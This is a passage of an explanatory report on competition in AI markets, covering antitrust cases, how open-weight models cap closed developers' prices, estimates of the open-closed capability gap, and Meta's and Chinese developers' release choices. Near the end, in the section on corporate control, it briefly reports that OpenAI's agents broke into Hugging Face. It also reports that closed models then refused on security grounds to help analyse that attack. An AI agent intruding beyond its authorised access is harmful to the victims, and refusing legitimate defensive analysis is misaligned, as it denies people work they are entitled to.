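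That benefit would be real, since distillation helps followers keep their development costs down. But under Wei and colleagues' definition, a policy counts as capture only if it also harms the public, and a narrow rule against using thousands of fake accounts to copy a model might not. A rule that scared customers away from all Chinese models would be much harder to defend on those grounds, especially as Ball himself doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

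### Competition law as a tool

Competition authorities can act directly against only some kinds of market power. In the United States, a company may lawfully hold a monopoly and charge high prices, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids it to win or keep that monopoly by shutting rivals out. A developer that leads because it built a better model has broken no competition law, even if its customers depend on it completely.

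The table lists the main cases that bear on AI, with the time from the formal start to the first significant outcome.

| Case | Dates | Months | Remedy | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC study of cloud and AI partnerships | January 2024 to January 2025 | 12 | None | Companies kept their deals |
| UK review of Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 to March 2025 | 15 | None | Partnership continued |
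| US case against Google over search | October 2020 to September 2025 | 58 | Ban on exclusive deals, and duty to share some data | Rivals can compete with Gemini for default placement |
| UK designation of Google in search | January to October 2025 | 9 | Power to impose conduct rules | Covers AI answers in search, but not the Gemini assistant |
| EU case against Meta over WhatsApp | December 2025 to February 2026 | 2 | Threat of a temporary order | Meta offered rival chatbots access for a fee |

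The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents. Its staff report of January 2025, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the cloud companies had received equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to obtain compute, raise the cost of switching suppliers, and give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor. The report was a study, so it ordered no changes, and the partnerships have since grown.

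The Google case produced the only court-ordered remedy in the table. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. When he chose remedies a year later, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had become a rival way to find information. But he barred exclusive deals for both search and the Gemini app, so that Google could not repeat the strategy in AI, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

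The US Justice Department at first also wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the idea in March 2025 after Anthropic argued that a forced sale would hurt its ability to compete. The sale could have weakened one of Google's main challengers. The ban on exclusive deals also has limits. In January 2026 Apple chose Gemini to power a new version of its Siri assistant, which the ruling allows as long as Apple remains free to use other models.

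Other investigations were less advanced in early 2026. The European Commission had opened a case in December 2025 over Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' content for AI, and British officials had proposed letting publishers keep their work out of Google's AI answers. In the United States, the FTC was still examining Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses more than a year after starting its investigation. The subpoenas it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 concern consumer protection rather than market power.

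### Is competition law any faster?

The Google case took 58 months to reach a remedy, almost as long as the 63 months between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement. At METR's slowest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about nine times during the case. The government sued two years before ChatGPT was released. A government can use existing competition law without waiting to pass a new statute, but courts must still define the market, decide whether the company broke the law, and hear appeals.

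Authorities move faster when they can identify one harmful act and stop it temporarily. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service from January 15, 2026. By the end of December, Italy's competition authority had ordered it to suspend the policy, and Meta exempted Italian phone numbers. The European Commission threatened a similar order two months after opening its own case. Meta offered access for a fee, a response that can concede little because a high enough fee would work like a ban. Still, these interventions were faster than any safety statute in this field, and they protected rivals before they had lost most of their users.

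An investigation can also change a company's behaviour before regulators reach a decision. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators in the US and Europe were examining the partnership. In January 2025 it also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity. OpenAI badly needed more chips by then, so regulatory pressure was probably only part of the reason.

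Merger review is the one part of competition law designed to act in advance. Large American deals must wait while the authorities examine them, so the authorities can challenge a purchase like Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face before the companies combine. But AI investors have often gained influence over a company without buying it outright. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that neither Amazon's nor Google's investment in Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation. It reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI after a 15-month review, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

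## How open-weight models limit dominant developers

A customer who thinks a developer charges too much can switch to an open-weight model, if one can do the work, without waiting for a competition authority to act. Many customers never switch, but the developer has to set its prices knowing that they could.

### The price ceiling

Economists call the best alternative to a deal an outside option. Suppose a task is worth Vc to a customer who uses a closed model and Vo to the same customer with an open model, which costs po. The open model leaves the customer Vo − po better off. The closed model has to do at least as well, so the most its seller can charge is

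po + Vc − Vo

Suppose a law firm wants a summary of a contract. The closed model's summary is worth $10 to the firm, and the open model's is worth $8.50 because a lawyer has to correct more mistakes. A hosting company charges $1 for the open model's summary, which leaves the firm $7.50 better off, so the closed model's seller can charge at most $2.50. That price includes the full $1.50 of extra value from the better summary, but only $1 for the part of the job that the open model does equally well.

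If the open model cannot do the task, the firm cannot switch to it, and the price ceiling returns to $10. Competition from other closed developers may still push the price lower.

Open models limit a closed developer's prices most where customers don't need the best model. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, distinguish uses that only need a model to be good enough from uses where customers want the best one. Once an open model sorts invoices reliably, a better model adds almost nothing. The closed model's value to the customer (Vc) is then nearly equal to the open model's (Vo), and the closed seller can charge little more than the open model's price (po). A bank defending its network against attackers who have the newest model may get much less value from one that is six months old.

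The ceiling can also fail for easy tasks if the seller charges one price for everything. Suppose the law firm has 100 tasks and serving them costs nothing. At $2.50 the seller wins all 100 and takes in $250. If the open model can't do 30 of them, the seller can take in $300 by charging $10 and giving up the other 70. The higher price earns more whenever the open model can't do more than 25 of the 100 tasks. But developers usually sell several models, so they can cut the price of a small one to compete with open models and keep the price of the best one high.

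New abilities in closed models keep restoring the higher price ceiling. Interconnects says that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". Suppose a new closed model can do a task worth $10, and customers buy the same number each month for two years. If an open model catches up after four months, with the same values as before, the developer can charge $10 for four months and $2.50 for the other 20, an average price of $3.75. If the open model takes ten months, the average is $5.63. The open-closed gap, the time by which the best open model trails the best closed one, therefore directly affects how much a developer can earn.

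### How large the gap is

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

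*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on a single day, December 3, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and it fell another day behind each day after that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using a different Artificial Analysis index, put the best open model three points below the closed leader on September 1. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) also reported a three-point gap in October, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early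 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index between versions, so the points are not strictly comparable, but a customer who read only the September figure would have greatly underestimated the gap three months later.

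Open models are further behind closed models on some tasks than on others. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had put the gap at four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the range. On 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

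| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average over five months | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability on one day | 93 days |

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models (CAISI). The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's next model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated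 networks. Moonshot released the weights in November, about five months after the Anthropic model came out, and AISI judged that the gap had stayed broadly the same.

Mozilla's own breakdown is just as uneven. Kimi K3 came first when developers voted blind on website code. But on professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. A customer who needs that ability would hardly see DeepSeek's model as a substitute, so "four months behind" does not describe the gap for them. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) also objects to treating the gap as one number.

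### Why the estimates differ

Analysts disagree partly about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI considers an open model to have caught up with an older closed model if the difference between their scores could plausibly be due to chance. When it requires the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six.

How far open models appear to lag depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Epoch AI thinks open developers may tune their models more aggressively for public tests. If so, the private figure is closer to what a customer with an unusual task will experience.

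Even the direction of the trend depends on the method. That comparison found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the gap was widest a month earlier, at 9.8 months, and had since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. The 9.8-month figure comes from pairing DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus. SemiAnalysis paired DeepSeek V3 with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which would make the gap about seven months. Because each trend depends on a few releases, claims that the gap is closing or widening are less certain than estimates of its rough size.

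Mozilla fits a trend to METR's time horizons and estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. It concludes that either kind of model can handle tasks under eight hours and that neither can handle tasks over 12. That is too simple, because METR's usual horizon allows a 50% failure rate, which few customers would accept. For customers who need reliable work, the range in which only a closed model is good enough probably starts well below eight hours.

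Unreleased models very likely make the true gap in ability larger than all these figures. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and Epoch AI makes the same point about its own index. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and open models match it four months after that, its own staff have a seven-month lead. Open developers also have unreleased models, which offsets part of this lead. Moonshot, for example, sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. Outsiders can't reliably measure how long either kind of developer holds its models back.

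For prices, though, the relevant gap is between released models, because a developer cannot charge customers for a model it doesn't sell. A developer's lead in unreleased models matters for its own research, which customers' option of switching to an open-weight model does not limit.

### Who uses open models

The most detailed public data on use comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. The researchers Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue analysed its 2025 data and found, according to MIT Sloan, that closed models processed nearly 80% of tokens (the word-sized units of text that models read and write). Open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. Closed models also took about 96% of the revenue, ITPro reports. If both shares are right, customers paid about six times as much per token for closed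 models as for open ones.

Nagle concluded in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models dominate, "but not necessarily because they're better". He may be right that some customers overpay out of habit. But a model that scores 90% as high on benchmarks can be worth much less than 90% as much, because the saving on tokens soon disappears if an engineer has to spend an extra half-hour fixing its mistakes. Vc and Vo in the formula can therefore differ widely even when test scores are close.

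OpenRouter's traffic has since moved sharply towards open models. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that they accounted for 69.1% of tokens in a later snapshot. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. On August 3, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

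*State of AI* (2026) analyzes 100 trillion tokens of traffic from OpenRouter. This traffic is a poor guide to market share because it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, companies with their own contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone who runs open weights on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy. For these reasons, it is hard to accept the study's claim that the traffic is a representative cross-section of how people use models. The data is still a reasonable test of whether customers will use alternatives, and it suggests that many switch when it is easy.

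Even so, the dominant developers kept growing. Open models may have held prices down, but demand for the newest closed models rose much faster than any price fell.

### What open models cost

AISI compared the costs of open and closed models on cyber tasks that both models in each pair always solved, which makes the comparison unusually direct. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, though AISI ran the open models through other hosts.

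The most capable open models offer a smaller and less dependable discount. Mozilla's September comparison found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model. A month later, Moonshot set the list price of Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison points out that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

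Developers of open models can also raise prices. On August 16 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. Even if the whole cost of AISI's 28-cent task had risen by a factor of 4.6, the task would have cost about $1.29, roughly a tenth of what it cost with Opus 4.5.

By Mozilla's count, the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell to about one-sixtieth of its original level in 45 months. Open models don't explain the whole drop, because chips and software also improved and closed developers competed with one another, and the figures don't separate these causes. The best evidence that open models give customers an outside option is still the behaviour of customers who can switch, but this behaviour shows how customers respond to prices more than how developers set them.

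### Why fewer open models reach production

Getting access to an open model is easier than running a business on it. SlashData, a research firm, surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla in May 2026 (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. But Mozilla reports that just 51% had put an open model into production, where customers or staff depend on it, compared with 63% for closed models.

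Mozilla blames missing tools and support. Larger companies were more likely than small ones to have closed models in production, but hardly more likely to have open ones, which suggests that money alone doesn't solve the problem. The most common difficulties with open models were:

- the cost of infrastructure or compute (27%)
- security, privacy or compliance (26%)
- maintenance and updates (24%)
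- the complexity of deploying and hosting a model (23%)
- a lack of specialised support (22%)

Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. Developers who had given up on open models mentioned operational problems more often than those who had stayed, but mentioned cost and compliance about as often.

This supports Mozilla's explanation, but Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI and has an interest in finding that the models are fine and the tools need investment. The 17% figure may also understate the importance of quality, because a developer may experiment with a model that is wrong one time in ten but not let it answer customers.

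Either way, these difficulties raise the ceiling for the closed seller. If running the open model costs the law firm another d per task in staff time and equipment, the most the closed seller can charge becomes

po + d + Vc − Vo

If d is $2, the ceiling rises from $2.50 to $4.50. If d is $7.50, the open model no longer leaves the firm any better off, and the ceiling returns to $10. Closed developers lower their customers' costs by including the security certifications and data-handling terms that corporate lawyers ask for. Better tools for open models would therefore hold down the prices of closed models even if the open models themselves did not improve.

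### Exit

Open weights protect customers from unwanted changes to a model as well as from high prices. A closed developer can withdraw, weaken or replace a model, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. AISI describes downloaded weights as a dependable base that providers "can't change or deprecate". A bank that has tested an open-weight model for a year can keep running the version it tested.

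Customers who use a hosting company get much of the same protection. Moving to another host that runs the same weights is much easier than switching models, because a different model may respond differently to every instruction the customer has written. Competition between hosts should therefore keep prices close to the cost of running the model. The original developer has to compete with these hosts too. When DeepSeek raised its prices in August, customers could look for another host for the weights it had already published. By contrast, only Anthropic and its licensed partners can sell access to Claude.

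However, all hosts need chips, so a shortage can raise all their prices at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. If hosts in the example had to charge $2 instead of $1, the closed seller's price ceiling would rise to $3.50, even if neither model changed.

The option of switching to an open model also becomes less valuable over time. A downloaded model doesn't get worse, but it falls further behind newer models each month, and a customer who wants a better open model depends on somebody else to train and release one. Switching also helps only customers who have prepared for it. A company that first tries an open model when its closed model disappears may need weeks to rewrite its instructions and check the results. It could switch much faster if it already used an open model for some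 of its work. Half of Mozilla's respondents already use both kinds.

### Expertise outside the companies

Published weights let anyone with suitable hardware examine a model's internal workings. AISI says that some of its research on model transparency requires access to weights. Legislators who can consult people outside the dominant developers depend less on the companies they regulate, which gives those companies less influence over the rules.

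Outsiders also adapt the models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts more than 160,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models. Those totals are a poor measure of quality, because a derivative can be anything from a specialised medical model to a copy in a different file format. But a company can raise Vo for its own tasks by further training an open model on its own documents. If the law firm's adapted model produced summaries worth $9.50, the closed seller's ceiling would fall to $1.50.

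Adapting open models works best for narrow, repetitive tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share in repetitive automation. It also says that closed laboratories could pull ahead in one area, possibly by training directly on user feedback. Developers of open models don't receive this feedback from copies that customers run privately, so the privacy that attracts customers to open weights may also make it slower to improve the next model.

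Outside experts learn less from weights than from source code. Lambert and Xu apply a saying about open-source software to AI: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In ordinary software, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and share the correction, but nobody can find a model's faults by reading trillions of numbers. Researchers can test a model, study its internal activity and retrain parts of it, but they often can't say why it makes a particular mistake. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders know more about these models than about closed ones, but much of the knowledge needed to build a frontier model stays inside the companies.

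### Linux, Android and Firefox

Advocates often argue that open models will do to OpenAI and Anthropic what open-source software did to earlier monopolies. Lambert and Xu call the operating system Linux "the antidote to the Windows monopoly" and say it now runs more than 90% of the world's cloud infrastructure. But Linux succeeded mostly in a different market. It kept Microsoft from controlling servers the way it controlled personal computers, while Windows remained dominant on desktops.

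Android, Google's open-source operating system for phones, gave manufacturers an alternative to building their own software. Lambert and Xu credit it with stopping Apple from controlling the smartphone market, but it did so by making Google powerful. Slater and Masiello note that Google keeps significant control over Android's development and that governments around the world have brought antitrust claims over Google's conduct. A phone maker can copy the open code, but most customers also expect Google's app store and services, which are not open.

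Mozilla's Firefox challenged Microsoft's Internet Explorer in the 2000s, when Explorer had almost no serious competition. Slater and Masiello think Firefox improved the market and gave people a choice. The browser market is still highly concentrated, now around Google's Chrome, which is built largely on open-source code. In all three cases an open product limited what an incumbent could do. None produced a market of many small companies, and in two of them Google became the new dominant company.

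The comparison between Linux and AI is weaker still on cost. Once programmers have written Linux, another copy costs almost nothing and runs on a computer the user already owns. An AI model uses expensive chips for every answer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips at one byte per weight. Smaller models are much easier to run, and in 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that those small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. But people who run models at home have to accept that delay, and Mozilla's September comparison put the best model for a single chip 23 points below the leader.

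Volunteers can't improve a model as easily as they improved Linux. Thousands of programmers can each correct a small part of an operating system, and its maintainers can combine the corrections. Users can retrain a model for their own purposes, but Slater and Masiello note that users remain bound by choices the developer made during the original training. Changing those choices usually means paying for a new training run. More than 1,000 researchers collaborated to train BLOOM, a multilingual model, with a grant of about €3 million for computing on a French public supercomputer. OpenAI spent more than 1,000 times as much on research compute in 2024.

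Free software also made the machines that run it more valuable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft pay nothing for Linux and charge customers for the computers it runs on. Slater and Masiello expected AI markets to develop similarly, with businesses growing around open models and possibly becoming concentrated themselves. The same three companies already own much of the world's AI compute, so they can profit when a customer leaves a closed model for an open one that runs in their data centres.

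## What open-weight release leaves under corporate control

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually keeps the training data and much of its method private. Users still need chips to run the model, so cloud companies can profit from open models.

### The parts of a model

A developer collects and filters training data, writes code to train the model on it, and runs that code on thousands of chips. The resulting model can continue a piece of text but follows instructions badly. In post-training, the developer uses worked examples and graded attempts to teach the model to answer questions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Finally, a host loads the weights onto chips and adds features such as search, memory and filters.

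| Part | What it lets an outsider do | In a typical open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and retrain it | Included |
| Software for running and adapting it | Do both efficiently | Often included |
| Original training code | Repeat or change the training | Usually missing or incomplete |
| Training data, or a full description | Trace a fault to its source, build an equivalent model | Missing |
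| Post-training data and methods | Reproduce the model's skills and safeguards | Described in outline at best |
| Compute | Train and serve models | User must buy or rent it |
| Hosting and user feedback | Offer a reliable service and improve it | User must build or buy it |

Meta's Muse Spark Open, released on October 15, 2026, included more than most open-weight releases. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It came with software for running the model quickly and for retraining it, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). These tools help users adapt the finished model, but they do not replace the data Meta trained it on.

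The user also needs hardware. At one byte per weight, the model would fill the memory of 11 Nvidia H100s. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports Apple's claim that four of its desktop computers together can produce more than 36 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person but not for a company with thousands of customers, which would probably rent chips. Three of the four places where Meta offered the download belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026).

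Mozilla found that none of 16 notable releases included the training-data recipe, though a few less popular ones do. Permission to use a model is easier to get than the means to rebuild it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report have a licence that the Initiative approves for software, but that doesn't mean they meet its definition of open-source AI. Developers have strong reasons to withhold the data. It is expensive to assemble, and a full list of the books and websites they copied would help anyone who wanted to sue them.

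### The argument that "open" AI is closed

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against relying on openness in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024. They accept that an open model can be easier to inspect, reuse and build on. But after examining the data, human labour, software tools and computing power behind AI, they conclude that openness alone does not change the concentration of power. A start-up that downloads a model still depends on the large companies for most of what it needs to compete with them.

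They also argue that openness can serve a large company's strategy. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit that researchers around the world use to build models. Outsiders find its faults and write extensions that Meta can adopt, and engineers join Meta already knowing its tools. A company that gives away a model can benefit in similar ways.

Giving away a model can also increase demand for whatever the company sells alongside it. Suppose a closed developer charges $1 for a task and spends 40 cents of that on chips and electricity. A host running an open model has the same costs but charges 50 cents. If the lower price leads customers to buy twice as many tasks, they still spend $1, but 80 cents of it now goes to the companies that supply the computing, double what they received before, and the closed developer receives nothing.

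Haese and Peukert examined 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that outside contributions rose after a new company joined a project and stayed higher over the following year. This counts against the critics' fear that companies crowd out volunteers. But companies may prefer to join projects that are already growing, and a project can attract more contributors while one company still decides which contributions to accept. Haese and Peukert also warn that shared software can become a chokepoint. In 2021 the company behind Elasticsearch, a popular search engine, changed its licence terms, and others had to build their own version.

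*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a library whose books are free to everyone but so numerous that readers can't find anything without hiring a private guide. The books are still public, but the guides control who benefits from them. Open weights are similar because anyone may download them, but only people with chips and engineers can use them.

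How damaging this is depends on which power one wants to limit. Open models cap prices as long as several hosts can run the weights and compete with one another, even if customers own no data centre and don't know what is in the training data. Weights can also get users around a refusal of access, again without the training data. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, which refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines instead, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

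The critics have a stronger case about frontier research, the ownership of compute and influence over the rules, because access to weights gives outsiders little help with any of these. The AI Now Institute, which West helps to lead, doesn't reject openness either. It calls openness "a tool, not a cure" and wants it combined with antitrust enforcement, public computing and legally enforced audits.

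### Meta's changes of policy

Open weights limit companies' control over prices and access only if somebody keeps publishing them. Meta had been the leading American publisher of open weights since it launched its Llama models in February 2023, but Tan and colleagues warned in 2025 that it could stop whenever it liked.

On April 8, 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept it closed. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from Llama, though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would follow. On August 10, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, *Meta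 embraces open-source AI models again*, 2026).

Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its best model, within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It published them a little over nine weeks later. Three days before that, it had released a closed model, Muse Wonder. AiSeek reports that Meta ranks Muse Wonder above Muse Spark 1.2, so the company has returned to open weights while keeping its best model closed.

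One explanation is that companies open their models when they are behind. A follower earns little from selling access, so it gives up little by publishing the weights, and it can take customers from the leaders. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it wanted a political argument for government support. If this is right, a company that publishes weights to catch up might stop once it succeeds. But Meta's history doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. *Life After Llama* points out that Meta closed Muse Spark in April even though the model was weak at coding and agentic work.

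### Chinese developers

Chinese developers had already replaced Meta as the main supplier of open models, so customers didn't have to wait for Meta. In February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads against 476 million, UC Today reports. Through its AI-Plus policy, China's government promotes open releases to spread Chinese models around the world and reduce dependence on American ones.

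A government that promotes open releases can also discourage them, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep models closed. Open models account for only about 4% of the revenue from AI use, according to Mozilla, so their developers need other income or patient investors. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and it has already kept some of its largest models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025.

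Having many publishers gives less protection than it seems, because a single cause could stop them all. Suppose five companies publish strong open models and each has a 30% chance of stopping in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stop is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if there is also a 10% chance that one government will stop all five, the combined risk is just over 10%. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so this kind of shared risk is realistic.

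### Distillation

Some open developers may depend on the closed companies too. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". For each prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y, and q(y) the student's probability of giving the same answer. Training adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

where the sum covers every possible answer. Suppose the teacher chooses one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. With natural logarithms, a student that splits its answers evenly has a loss of 0.69. If it learns to copy the 80–20 split, the loss falls to 0.50, which is the minimum. An outsider usually can't see a closed model's probabilities, but it can collect a large number of answers and train the student to make those answers more likely. With enough of them, this comes to much the same thing.

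Distillation is a normal technique when the developer owns both models, as when Meta trained the open Muse Glimmer on the closed Muse Spark. The dispute is over copying a competitor's model without permission, which Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing.

Anthropic says MiniMax extracted 13 million exchanges. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 15 trillion or more now used to train large models. That much text could not have supplied most of a model's knowledge, but it could still be very valuable in post-training, where a small number of good examples can change how a model reasons or uses tools.

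A developer that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so the method is much better for following the leaders than for overtaking them. Closed companies can make copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning, limiting suspicious accounts, or waiting longer before releasing models. If open developers depend heavily on distillation, these measures would widen the gap between open and closed models and raise prices. The effect might be small if Dean Ball is right that distillation can't explain Kimi K3's performance.

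### If releases stop

Hosts could keep selling access to the existing weights, so closed developers would still face competition on everything the last open models could do, but not on new abilities.

In the earlier pricing example, a task costs $10 until an open model catches up and $2.50 afterward. With a four-month lag, the price averages $3.75 over two years. A one-year pause in releases would lengthen the lag to 16 months and double the average to $7.50. If no open model ever caught up, the price would stay at $10 unless competition from other closed companies lowered it.

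In the meantime, users could retrain the old weights to add recent information or improve the model at one job, but they could hardly build its successor without the original data and a great deal of compute. Most customers can ignore the training data as long as new weights keep arriving. The missing parts matter most if releases stop, because somebody else then has to know how to make new weights.

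### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the main threat to open releases seemed to be the US government, which was debating how to respond to Chinese models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on July 24, a letter asking the government to avoid premature restrictions. Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views (Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

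OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the open-weights letter. Constantin pointed out that these were the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. Meta's best model was closed at the time and Microsoft resold OpenAI's models, so James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, oversimplifies slightly in saying that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. But most of the signatories stood to gain from cheap models. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that runs them, and Fortune (2026) noted that wider adoption of open models would increase chip sales. Box and ServiceNow build software on top of them, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise pay closed developers. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, two non-profits with a long commitment to open source, also signed.

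Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* noted that OpenAI signed while the White House was accusing China of stealing from Anthropic. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, and Microsoft later closed the list. Anthropic never signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that increasingly capable open models are hard to control because nobody can revoke or update weights after release.

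The letter didn't commit anyone to publish a model, which makes the late signatures less surprising. OpenAI and Google could support other companies' right to release weights and still keep their own best models closed. Signing may also have been an easy way to answer accusations that they wanted the government to remove their competitors. Axios concluded, probably correctly, that a company's business model helps to predict its position on open weights, but that doesn't make the letter's arguments wrong.

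The letter also defended distillation as a widely used technique, but called for the government to use narrow legal measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". It did not say how to tell the two apart, and the signatories would have found it hard to agree on an answer. OpenAI had lobbied for government help against large-scale distillation, while many of the smaller signatories build on models whose developers may have used it.

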